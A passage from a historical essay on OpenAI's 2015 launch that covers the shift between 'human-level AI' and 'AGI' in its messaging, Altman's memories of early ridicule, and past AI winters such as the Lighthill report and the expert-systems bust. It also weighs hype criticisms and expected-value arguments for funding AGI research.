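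OpenAI promised a good outcome for all, but Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, asked "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" (reprinted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). Some of OpenAI's backers were known libertarians whose values the wider public might not share. Lin also thought the project could still go wrong without a profit motive.

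### "Human-level AI" in public and "AGI" in a draft

Altman has said that OpenAI declared its intention to work on AGI when it launched. But in its founding announcement OpenAI used only the older phrase, "human-level AI", for systems that would match people on "virtually every intellectual task".

The founders seem to have kept to this vocabulary in the following weeks. On the podcast Talking Machines, Sutskever spoke of "full human-level AI" and thought it might be some decades away, according to a passage transcribed in *Sutskever on Talking Machines* (Muehlhauser, 2016). On Reddit, the user with the genie asked about artificial general intelligence by name, and Karpathy answered at length without repeating the phrase.

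The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Altman and Musk at the launch, and Slate Star Codex reprinted part of the conversation. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman answered, "I expect that it will". This was a bolder prediction than AGI, though he did not use the term.

An earlier draft of OpenAI's launch announcement was more direct about AGI. On 22 November 2015, Brockman sent Musk a link to "the latest early draft", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The linked document, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, presents the lab as the first group in YC Research, a non-profit that Altman had set up alongside the start-up investor Y Combinator. It contains the sentence "Our long-term goal is to build beneficial AGI." It also compares AGI to the International Space Station, as something that all of humanity should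 achieve and own.

The document stayed editable, so its wording may have changed after Brockman sent it. But it looks like an early version, because it uses the lab's old name, gives the funders' commitment as "more than $100M" instead of $1 billion, and lists Altman and Musk as advisers. If this is the text that Musk saw, the founders removed the term AGI in the three weeks before the launch.

It is unclear why the founders dropped the term. In the same email, Brockman told Musk that it was "mostly important that our messaging appeals to the research community", or at least to the people they wanted to hire. If they dropped the term because they feared it would put researchers off, that would be good evidence for Altman's claim that people in the field were not supposed to say it. But Brockman also wrote that he didn't want to soften the message and would be comfortable with a stronger one.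 The founders rewrote most of the text in those weeks, and the change of term could have been a small part of that rewrite.

The term "AGI" came back in March 2019, when Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the organisation existed to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They defined AGI as automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is close to Nilsson's employment test and narrower than the 2015 wording, "virtually every intellectual task".

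### What Altman remembers

Altman gave his best-known account in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, in an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Sam Altman*, 2023). He called OpenAI "a misunderstood and badly mocked organization" and said that when it announced at the end of 2015 that it would work on AGI, "people thought we were batshit insane". He recalled that an eminent AI scientist at a large industrial lab had privately messaged individual reporters to say that OpenAI's people weren't very good, that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI, and that he couldn't believe the reporters were giving the group any attention. Altman did not name the scientist.

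Altman returned to the subject in November 2024, in an episode of Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* with Garry Tan, the firm's chief executive. He said that people in the field "weren't allowed" to say they were going after AGI, because it seemed impossibly crazy and "borderline irresponsible". By his account, the declared goal had attracted good young researchers while the derision had come from "mediocre old people", and he took the combination as a good sign. He also recalled eminent figures telling the group that its beliefs were wrong and harmful, and that it would bring on another AI winter. Tan, who worked with Altman at Y Combinator in those years, said he too remembered "a rash of criticism".

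### Comparing the record with the memory

Records from 2015 and 2016 support some of what Altman remembers. He told Tan that critics wanted OpenAI to spread its resources over many bets instead of one, and Bubeck had made that criticism the weekend of the launch. Altman also recalled an early flip chart with the founders' plan to build a big unsupervised model (one that learns from data without labelled answers) and then solve reinforcement learning. Sutskever named similar priorities on Reddit in January 2016.

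His memory is less reliable on how researchers regarded deep learning. He told Tan that OpenAI's core beliefs were that deep learning works and that it gets better with scale, and called both somewhat heretical. By December 2015 the first belief was close to orthodox. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were investing heavily in deep learning, and Bubeck complained that OpenAI was following the big companies. The second belief was more unusual, if it meant that larger networks would keep improving until they approached general intelligence. Bubeck insisted that researchers had to answer fundamental theoretical questions before anyone could "brute force" a way to AI.

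Altman's account of the launch needs only a small correction, about the term AGI. Goertzel read the announcement as a commitment to AGI, and any attentive researcher could have read it that way. Altman may also be mixing the announcement with his conversations with recruits that year, when he says he was explicit about the goal.

Published comments about the quality of the team contradict the unnamed scientist. Lawrence praised the first appointments, and MIT Technology Review called Sutskever a wunderkind. Not every established figure was hostile, either. OpenAI's first advisers included Bengio and Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing who was then 75.

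None of this refutes Altman's story about the reporters, since a scientist who wanted to damage a rival's reputation without harming his own would have done it in private, leaving no trace in the published posts. The story is specific enough that a reporter who had kept one of the messages could confirm it, but until someone does, it rests on Altman's word. It also describes only one person's behaviour, so it cannot show that contempt was common.

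Some evidence suggests that contempt existed. Legg similarly remembers eye-rolling, though he too was a founder. Ng's joke about Alpha Centauri is better evidence, because Krakovna wrote it down that month. Ng was joking about people who worried about general AI, and he also said that somebody should be studying its long-term safety. But a junior researcher who heard a leading scientist get a laugh that way would have had reason to think that ambitious talk might be ridiculed too.

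The people who published their views also had reasons to hold back. Bubeck and Langford both worked for Microsoft, which competed with OpenAI for staff, and Bubeck stated that his opinions were not his employer's. A researcher who thought OpenAI absurd could write about something else, as most of the thousands of people at NIPS did. The surviving posts therefore probably make researchers seem more favorable to OpenAI than they were.

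Altman, like Legg, has a motive to remember more scorn than he received. A story of early mockery also makes OpenAI's critics today look like the same people repeating a mistake. In his conversation with Tan, he agreed that founders should press on if the world's objections make no sense to them. Tan had earlier brought up a much-loved story about how Altman talked his way into Y Combinator as a student. Altman said such stories get "slightly apocryphal" and remembered a duller version involving a rescheduled interview.

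The charge that talk of AGI was irresponsible is the hardest to find in the record of those weeks. Alexander thought OpenAI's plan was dangerous because it might work. The machine-learning researchers Lawrence, Bubeck and Langford had practical and scientific doubts, but none of them accused OpenAI of endangering the field's reputation or funding. If eminent researchers made that accusation in December 2015, they seem to have made it in conversation.

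More open hostility appeared in print once OpenAI was better established. In July 2017 fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning to a wide public, published *Thoughts on OpenAI, reinforcement learning, and killer robots*. The post said fast.ai differed from OpenAI in its goals, values, motivations and audience, and described AGI as the interest of people drawn to philosophical questions and fears of extinction. It described OpenAI's researchers as an elite team with doctorates from the most impressive universities, and held this against them rather than questioning their ability.

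## Why some researchers called public talk of AGI irresponsible

The charge that public talk of AGI was irresponsible concerned the harm it could do to others, not only whether it was true. Sam Altman remembers hearing this charge, but hardly anyone printed it when OpenAI launched. A founder who wrongly expects AGI by 2030 may not harm anyone else by being wrong, and a researcher can call such talk irresponsible without thinking AGI impossible. Yann LeCun, whose warnings about hype are the best known, expected machines to rival human intelligence eventually. "It's clearly a matter of time," he said in Piatetsky's *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (2014).

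LeCun worried that talk of AGI would lead to another AI winter. Other researchers worried more that it would frighten and mislead the public, or draw too much money and talent into a single method.

### How bold claims could hurt the whole field

According to the argument about AI winters, a bold claim by a company or laboratory raises what funders and the public expect from AI. When the results fall short, funders blame the whole field, because few of them can tell one research group's promises from another's. Researchers who promised little then lose their support along with those who promised too much.

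Overselling is hard to prevent because the group that makes the claim gets its money straight away, while the later loss falls on everyone who works on AI. Even a researcher who foresees the backlash has some reason to oversell, because others may do so anyway.

LeCun made this argument to journalists in a Google+ post in 2013, shortly before Facebook appointed him to run its new AI laboratory. The psychologist Gary Marcus quoted the post in a New Yorker essay, *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (Marcus, 2014). LeCun wrote that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and could not deliver. He said this had happened to neural networks twice, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s. He advised reporters to ignore any start-up that claimed 90% accuracy on some random task, and to be even more suspicious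 if it also claimed to base its software on the principles of the human brain. The description fits Vicarious, which announced its CAPTCHA result that October, though Marcus does not quote LeCun naming a company.

Researchers had made much the same argument during the previous boom. At AAAI's annual conference in 1984, in a discussion later printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts McDermott's worst case in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. In that scenario, within five years the American and Japanese government programmes would fail, every start-up would go under and funding for AI would vanish. Researchers would hurry to rename their projects. McDermott thought this unlikely,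 and mentioned that some people were calling the scenario the AI winter.

LeCun's history mixes setbacks in which researchers dropped a method with setbacks in which funders abandoned AI. The decline of neural networks in the 1990s was the first kind. Many machine-learning researchers moved to other methods that worked as well or better on the computers of the time, which was hard on LeCun and others who had stayed with neural networks. He also told Piatetsky that none of the past waves had been a complete failure, because each had left new tools and algorithms behind. Showing that bold claims harm researchers who didn't make them requires cases in which those claims caused funding for the whole field to dry up. People usually cite the Lighthill report of 1973 and the collapse of the expert-systems market in the late 1980s.

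### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main public funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey AI. He was an authority on fluid dynamics but had no background in AI, and he spent about two months on the survey. The council published it with comments by four other scientists in a volume now called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

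Lighthill approved of using computers to automate particular tasks and to model the brain. He found respectable progress in both areas, though less than researchers had hoped for. He was much harsher about work intended to bridge the two, which was the closest thing in his survey to research on AGI. This mostly meant building robots and programs that imitated human abilities in a small artificial world, such as a table covered with blocks.

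He did complain that some publicised predictions had gone further than most AI researchers expected, and that their "lamentable failure" had embarrassed the field. Respected scientists were still telling him in letters that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

But the general cause he singled out was technical. The number of possible combinations grows extremely fast as a program has more to take into account, a problem he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program can take any of ten actions at each step, it has a million sequences to consider when planning six steps ahead and a trillion when planning twelve. A computer a million times faster would only double the length of the plan. Programs that stacked blocks successfully were therefore unlikely to cope with an ordinary kitchen,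 and more modest researchers would have met the same obstacle.

The council also had concerns of its own, as the AI researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The historian Jon Agar shows in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council steered Lighthill's supposedly independent report before he wrote it, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls this "quite a strong steer". Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, an earlier column for the same magazine, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Agar also argues that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill would probably have disliked the bridging work whatever its advocates had said about it.

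Publicity did Michie's group some harm within its own university. Agar quotes James Fleck, who studied the growth of the field, on why other departments there were hostile to AI. Fleck mentions a "surfeit of publicity" but gives more weight to how little teaching the AI researchers did.

According to the overview that accompanies the report online, Britain's academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The report's effect elsewhere is much less clear. In the United States, most AI funding came from ARPA, a military research agency. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. Legislators feared that the armed forces had too much power over universities, and their decision had little to do with AI researchers' promises.

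The field did not shrink either. Haigh found that membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the first AI winter. He suspects that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. Lighthill based some of his best arguments on overclaiming, but technical limits and the council's quarrel with Edinburgh explain more of what happened.

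Machine translation had been punished more obviously a few years earlier. American agencies spent heavily on it until 1966, when a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA published a damning report and the funding ended. Yet ARPA kept funding other AI research generously. The funders in that case could tell one part of the field from another, contrary to the argument's premise that they cannot.

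### The expert-systems boom and bust

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from interviews with specialists, such as the rules a doctor uses to identify a blood infection. One called XCON worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Investors rushed to fund similar products, and two MIT spinoffs sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers.

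Overclaiming did much to inflate this boom. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three companies, held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the judgement of a skilled professional. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing without massive public investment in expert systems. In 1983 DARPA (formerly ARPA) started the Strategic Computing Initiative and sold it to Congress by promising military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. The plan assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use as soon as computers improved.

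The methods were not ready. DARPA abandoned its vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new ones to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this for its own systems, and few other firms could afford to do the same. *AI winter*, a Wikipedia article (October 2014 version), dates the collapse of the Lisp-machine market to 1987. By then ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough for much less money. Budget politics also played a part, since the Reagan administration was cutting spending and DARPA's leaders had become more interested in high-performance computing.

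This is the best historical support for the argument, and McDermott's worst case largely came true on the schedule he gave. But the hype could do damage only once the products had disappointed. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold idea that might not prove practical and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. The databases worked, customers kept buying them, and one of the start-ups, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses.

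The claims that failed in the 1980s were also mostly about narrow products. Promoters often presented expert systems as a less controversial alternative to artificial intelligence. Customers were angry about the cost of maintaining rules, and few had expected a machine to do everything. The most ambitious project of the period was Doug Lenat's Cyc, an attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. It also fell short, but it outlasted the boom, and a private company took it over in 1994. The AI winter that followed the boom, the worst on record, is therefore a better warning against overselling a product than against naming AGI as a goal.

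### Stating a goal and promising a result

Some early researchers promised general intelligence by a certain date. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of taking over every human function in organisations. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Marcus quotes Minsky in a tongue-in-cheek history, *AI isn't over yet nor yet in the right place*, and jokes that the hubris was good because "it raised a ton of money". Bold predictions did help the field get funding, though they may also have lost it some of that funding later.

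John McCarthy defended the goal of AI in his reply to Lighthill, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He complained that Lighthill had ignored the possibility that AI had aims of its own beyond automation and the study of the brain. But he also listed faults in the field, including that some inventors of general schemes for intelligent behaviour had published predictions of what computers would achieve and by when. He thought one such scheme would probably work in the end, but until then he wanted inventors to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". McCarthy had himself bet £250 on how well computers would play chess by 1978, and he lost.

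OpenAI's founding announcement was fairly responsible by McCarthy's standard because it gave no date. Shane Legg did give a date, 2028, but he hedged it by putting the probability at 50%.

In practice, it is hard to state AGI as a goal without seeming to promise it. A founder who asks investors for money to build AGI implies that their money has a reasonable chance of helping. Haigh, following Agar's work, describes how AI researchers blurred the boundary between particular techniques and general intelligence, so that narrow achievements sounded like vast promises. This left them exposed when critics like Lighthill asked what those techniques had to do with general intelligence. A lab that announces its goal and its results together can also create expectations without saying anything false. DeepMind's researchers promised nothing about AGI in their Atari paper, but they worked for a company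 that existed to build it, and a journalist could easily take a high score at Breakout for a step on the way.

Mainstream researchers could raise expectations too. In 2015 the Guardian interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently joined Google, and reported that the company was on the brink of developing algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation. Four years later, Marcus cited the interview in The Gradient's *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* and wrote that such machines were still a long way off. ChatGPT could hold a natural conversation by the end of 2022, so Hinton's optimism was premature but not absurd. Still, an interview with such a respected AI scientist probably raised expectations as much as any start-up's mission statement. The argument from AI winters is a good reason for everyone to be careful with claims about dates and capabilities, but a much weaker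 reason for a lab to keep quiet about its goal.

### Whether AGI talk frightened and misled the public

Andrew Ng jokingly compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His argument was that nobody has landed on Mars, so nobody knows what a crowded colony would be like or how to relieve the crowding, and anyone who works on the problem today is probably wasting their time. Members of the public who worry about general AI may also neglect problems that already exist.

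Zachary Lipton, then finishing a doctorate in machine learning at the University of California San Diego, made a longer case in 2017 in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a post on the blog Approximately Correct. He wrote that public interest in machine learning had grown much faster than public understanding, which rewarded people willing to publish nonsense. In his experience as a blogger, articles about deep learning attracted roughly ten times as many readers as other data science stories. When he told educated people what he did, they often asked about the Singularity, the moment when technology is supposed to transform human life beyond recognition. He called it a "quasi-religious event" with no reliable definition.

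Lipton argued that machine learning might affect people's jobs and freedom of speech, and that voters and politicians could not be expected to regulate it sensibly if they did not understand it. He thought cartoonish accounts of string theory were fairly harmless because string theory was unlikely to affect either.

Lipton was mainly criticising journalists, futurists and self-appointed experts. In the comments below the post, someone who is apparently Lipton praises Jack Clark, a former reporter who had moved to OpenAI, for describing developments in AI clearly. But the founders of the AGI labs had helped to supply material for the coverage Lipton criticised. His example of opportunistic journalism was a Vanity Fair article about Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and an AI apocalypse. His evidence is anecdotal, and he could not point to a law or a vote that misinformation about AGI had changed,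 but the anecdotes are believable and many researchers could have told similar ones.

Yoshua Bengio thought people should keep discussing AGI, but more accurately. In a January 2016 interview, excerpted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016), he said some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress so far. He added that machines did improve themselves, but very slowly and in very specialised ways, from millions of examples. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over the world. Yet when the interviewer asked whether it was still important to think about AI's eventual consequences, he answered, "We ought to be talking about these things."

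Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has made the fullest reply to Ng. He argues that a field trying to build human-level AI ought to ask what will happen if it succeeds. The first edition of the textbook, in the mid-1990s, already had a short section on the question. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he changes Ng's comparison. He argues that companies and governments, which are spending billions of dollars on making machines more intelligent, are more like people who plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

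Russell also doubts that experts can be sure a breakthrough is remote. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed getting power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. One mistake does not show that experts usually underestimate how close a breakthrough is, and AI researchers have more often been too optimistic. But a society that prepares only for what experts think is close will be unprepared if a breakthrough comes sooner than they expect.

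Russell's argument supports public discussion of AGI, including its dangers. It doesn't justify exaggerating how near AGI is, so it doesn't refute Lipton's complaint. But it does undermine the idea that silence was the responsible choice, because people who had never heard of AGI would be even less able to make sensible decisions about it.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Leading researchers had held such a discussion before DeepMind existed. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Ng. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI asked them to examine the myths and realities behind public anxieties and to consider whether the field needed research guidelines. Horvitz (2014) recalls in *One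 Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that one group studied near-term problems, another studied more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third studied law and ethics.

The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs liked the symbolism but did not think the two situations were alike. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), they noted that the biologists had faced urgent decisions, whereas AI researchers were openly somewhat disappointed with the pace of their field.

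Most members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They still wanted more research into predicting and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly, so that they could study its likelihood and possible consequences. The programme of IJCAI (2009), a large international AI conference, lists an hour-long session in July at which six members and the two chairs presented the panel's deliberations. Horvitz later built on the panel's work when he set up the One Hundred Year Study, a long-running series of reports on AI's effects on society.

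The panel was partly a reaction against other people's talk of AGI. It suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and focusing on problems researchers could act on sooner. Selman recalled in slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that warnings about risk had come from outside AI, and that the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Within about five years, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

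In 2009 AI researchers could discuss human-level AI and its dangers at a major conference, with the support of their professional society. But these researchers were senior, the society's president had asked them to do it, and most of them reached a reassuring conclusion. They might not have been as welcoming to a start-up that announced it was going to build human-level AI.

### Putting everything into one method

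Sébastien Bubeck complained in 2015 that OpenAI was staking almost everything on deep learning. Marcus thought the whole field was making this mistake. In his 2014 essay, he compared AI programmers looking for a single powerful mechanism to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had tried to explain all human thought by association. In 2018 he warned that overselling deep learning could stop researchers from trying new ideas and bring on another AI winter. He wanted them to treat deep learning as "one tool among many", according to MIT Technology Review's *The case against deep learning hype* (2018).

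Something similar had happened earlier to neural networks, the method Marcus's opponents now favoured. In the 1970s and 1980s the leading American laboratories worked on symbolic AI, and their members wrote the textbooks. Haigh quotes one from 1983 in which Elaine Rich dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, saying that no attempt had succeeded. About 30 years later, a network that started from random weights won the ImageNet competition. Computers in 1983 were far too slow to train such a network, so more support might not have produced deep learning much sooner. But a generation of students learned to ignore a method that later transformed their field.

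Ilya Sutskever had answered complaints like Bubeck's by pointing out that OpenAI's team was small. A lab that spreads its budget over ten methods may not take any of them far enough to learn whether it works. OpenAI was also spending private donations, much of which might never have gone to other AI research. A national science agency would have had a stronger duty to fund a range of methods.

Deep learning also turned out much better than its critics expected. In 2014 Marcus illustrated its limits with a program that sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable and missed the irony in one of them. Language models can now explain that irony. But this success has made the field concentrate on deep learning even more, and Sutskever's answer about a small team does not cover an entire field. LeCun stepped down from Meta, Facebook's parent company, and launched a start-up. Language Log's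 *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* cites a Financial Times interview from January 2026 in which he discusses the move and the limits of large language models. A doctoral student who wants to pursue a different approach has fewer options than a scientist of his reputation.

Talk of AGI probably did not cause this concentration. Before OpenAI existed, the big technology companies had already invested heavily in deep learning because it was good at recognising speech and images. The people who popularised the term AGI had also deliberately avoided tying it to a particular method.

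### The winter that has not come

As of late 2026, AI has had no field-wide funding collapse and investment is at record levels, which counts against the forecast of another winter. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle about four years after launching Strategic Computing, whereas OpenAI has lasted nearly 11 years and DeepMind nearly 16. LeCun said only that a backlash against deep learning "may happen", and Marcus warned only of a risk, so the lack of a collapse does not prove either of them wrong. But a researcher who kept quiet about AGI in 2015 to protect the field's funding was guarding against a collapse that has not happened.

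The main reason is that the results did not fall short as they did in the 1980s. Many companies and individuals found language models useful enough to pay for. The rest of the argument, about how funders treat careful researchers after a great disappointment, has therefore not been tested recently. Funding also now comes from different places. Haigh thinks early AI was vulnerable because it relied on a few government agencies and expensive computers, and had little to sell. The field now has plenty to sell, but it relies on even more expensive computers and gets much of its money from a few large companies.

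High investment offers little reassurance about the future either. When McDermott gave his warning in 1984, large corporations were rushing to set up AI groups, and anyone with a few months' experience could find a well-paid job. The Lisp-machine market collapsed three years later. Today's investors will have far more money to withdraw if they are disappointed.

The boom also does not show that talk of AGI was harmless. Investment totals do not measure how many people such talk frightened or misled, or which promising ideas went without support. The founders knew of no route to AGI in 2010 or 2015, so they could not have been confident that results would come in time to meet the expectations they were raising. They were taking a risk with other people's interests, even if it turned out well. That risk was probably smaller than the one Simon and Feigenbaum took, since the founding documents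 promised much less than they had.

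## Arguments for pursuing a goal nobody knew how to reach

The founders of the AGI labs did not know how to build AGI, so they and sympathetic researchers defended the goal on other grounds. They argued that the brain proves general intelligence is possible, that AI's history is too surprising for anyone to rule out early success, and that even a small chance of an enormous benefit is worth funding. They also argued that researchers can measure progress towards AGI without knowing how to reach it. These arguments justify different levels of commitment, from little more than studying the problem to spending a billion dollars on it.

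### The brain as proof that AGI is possible

Human brains have general intelligence, and they are physical systems. If a computer can reproduce whatever a physical system does, it could have general intelligence too. Legg and Hutter (2007) defended this premise in *Universal Intelligence*, writing that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics, given enough time. Quantum computers may solve some problems faster, but they cannot compute anything that an ordinary computer can't.

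"Enough time" might be longer than the age of the universe, so the argument also needs an estimate of how much computing the brain does. John Langford reached his upper limit, in *Learning to avoid not making an AI*, by multiplying three numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^4 connections per neuron × 10^2 signals a second = 10^17 operations a second

The first two numbers give 10^15 connections. Langford allowed each connection 100 signals a second and counted each signal as one operation, which gives a limit of 10^17 operations a second. A graphics processor running at 10^13 operations a second is 10,000 times slower. China's Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer of 2015, managed about 3.4 × 10^16 on a standard test, roughly a third of Langford's limit.

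Each of the three numbers is rough. If the average neuron fires once a second instead of 100 times, the total drops to 10^15. If imitating one signal takes 1,000 operations, because a real connection involves complicated chemistry, the total rises to 10^20. But if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 1,000-fold in about 20 years. Errors of this size would therefore change the date when the hardware becomes affordable, but it would still become affordable eventually.

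A computer that fast still needs a program. The same 10^17 operations a second could forecast the weather or search for prime numbers, and the estimate doesn't help an engineer choose the instructions that would produce intelligence. Langford recognized this, and thought the real difficulty began when researchers tried to break the problem into parts. He wrote that putting a man on the moon had been fairly straightforward by comparison, with "little confusion about the nature of the solution". Engineers could divide that problem into a rocket, a guidance system and a landing craft, and give each to a separate team. AI researchers had proposed many ways of dividing up intelligence, but the proposals were often incompatible and obviously incomplete.

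A critic can also accept that the brain is a physical system but doubt that existing computers are the right kind of machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took this view in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which argued that major advances in some areas would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, and that the only prototype was the "little-understood human brain".

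The argument from the brain is therefore a good answer to people who call AGI impossible, but it does little to address Sébastien Bubeck's 2015 complaint that the theory needed to build AGI was missing.

### Preparing for a surprise

In its founding announcement, OpenAI argued mainly from two past surprises in AI. Programs that mastered tasks such as chess had turned out to be much less general than people had hoped. Deep learning, which researchers had explored for decades, had then begun to give the best results on a wide variety of problems. OpenAI concluded that nobody could easily predict when human-level AI might come within reach. It added that when this happened, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

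OpenAI wrote "when" rather than "if", but its only support was that researchers seemed likely to "keep whittling away" at the limits of existing systems. The history it described supports a very late arrival as well as an early one, since the chess researchers succeeded and found that general intelligence did not follow. Both surprises are reasons to consider a wider range of dates in each direction.

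That is still a reasonable case for preparing. A town may build flood defences without expecting a flood this year, because a flood would do so much damage. But OpenAI planned to prepare for human-level AI by doing research that could make it arrive sooner, whereas flood defences don't make floods more likely. Its founders therefore needed a further reason why the people preparing for human-level AI should also build it.

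OpenAI wrote on its mission page of about 2017 that "by being at the forefront of the field" it could influence the conditions under which AGI was created. It also quoted one of its first advisers, Alan Kay: "The best way to predict the future is to invent it." In 2015 OpenAI had argued that prediction was hard, so an institution should be ready. Kay's saying suggests a different response to the same uncertainty, which is to build AGI oneself.

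OpenAI described its work as "discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence", and said on the same page that it chose long-term problems that required fundamental advances in what AI could do. It did not explain why such advances would lead to AGI, or why a staff of 60 was likely to make them.

The word "safe" had been much less prominent at the launch. Conn (2015) reproduced the founding announcement for the Future of Life Institute in *OpenAI Announced*, on the day it was released. In that copy, OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) quotes the same words. On OpenAI's website, the phrase now ends "as possible". The change may be an editing slip, and it is unclear when OpenAI made it. "Safely" was the only form of "safe" in the original announcement.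 OpenAI's purpose was to prepare for a dangerous technology, but at the launch it said surprisingly little about what that preparation would involve.

The argument from surprise also counts against OpenAI's choice of staff. If the history of AI shows that advances come from unexpected places, a research team of mostly deep-learning specialists was a strange way to prepare for the next one, because specialists may be slow to notice a promising technique in another field.

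### A small chance of a very large benefit

A project that will probably fail may still be worth funding if success would be valuable enough. Greg Brockman came close to this argument when he explained why he worked on OpenAI in his 2019 post with Sutskever. He expected AGI to have "extreme upside and downside", thought it might arrive within his lifetime, and wanted to increase the good effects and reduce the bad ones. Demis Hassabis was more specific about the benefits. Hodson reports that Hassabis told the Observer he expected AGI to master "cancer, climate change, energy, genomics, macro-economics [and] financial systems".

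Neither man put a number on the chance of success. In a hypothetical case, a lab costs $1 billion and AGI would be worth $10 trillion to the world. If the money buys a 1% chance of AGI, the expected benefit is $100 billion, or $99 billion after subtracting the cost. The project breaks even at a chance of one in 10,000.

OpenAI's founders thought AGI could also do great damage, so suppose building it might cause a disaster costing $100 trillion instead of producing the benefit. The table gives the expected gain or loss, after costs, for different chances of success and of disaster.

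| Chance that the lab builds AGI | If AGI never causes a disaster | If AGI has a 5% chance of causing one | If AGI has a 10% chance of causing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$999 billion | +$449 billion | −$101 billion |
| 1% | +$99 billion | +$44 billion | −$11 billion |
| 0.1% | +$9 billion | +$3.5 billion | −$2 billion |
| 0.01% | $0 | −$0.55 billion | −$1.1 billion |

With these numbers, the chance of disaster matters more than the chance of success. If the chance of disaster is above one in 11, the project has an expected loss however likely the lab is to succeed, and a more capable lab makes that loss bigger. The first column of the table also overstates the lab's contribution, because the lab should be credited only with the difference its own work makes. If another company would have built the same system five years later, the lab has only made it available five years sooner.

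Critics object that this reasoning would support any project grand enough. A promoter might ask for $1 billion to abolish ageing and value success at $1,000 trillion. The project would then break even with a one-in-a-million chance of success. If a funder says the real chance is one in a billion, the promoter can claim a benefit a thousand times larger. Nobody has experience judging such small probabilities, so the funder cannot easily refuse. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a good reason to believe in God.

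Defenders of AGI research can reply that the chance of success was never that small. Brains already had general intelligence, deep learning was improving quickly, and Shane Legg put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. A funder who thought Legg was far too optimistic might still have put OpenAI's chance of success at 1%, and people back ordinary business ventures at similar odds.

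This reply addresses tiny probabilities but not the chance of disaster, for which the founders had no comparable evidence. OpenAI wrote in 2015 that the benefit was "hard to fathom" and the damage "equally hard to imagine". Someone who cannot estimate either figure doesn't know which column of the table applies, so they cannot use the calculation to show that the project is worthwhile.

### Measuring progress without a route

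Legg, who was at DeepMind by 2011, wanted a way to measure progress toward general intelligence even without a known route to it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) wrote that until researchers had a more precise definition of intelligence, the quest for generally intelligent machines would "lack reliable techniques for measuring progress". The Turing test was little help because every machine of the time failed it, so it could not distinguish better machines from worse ones.

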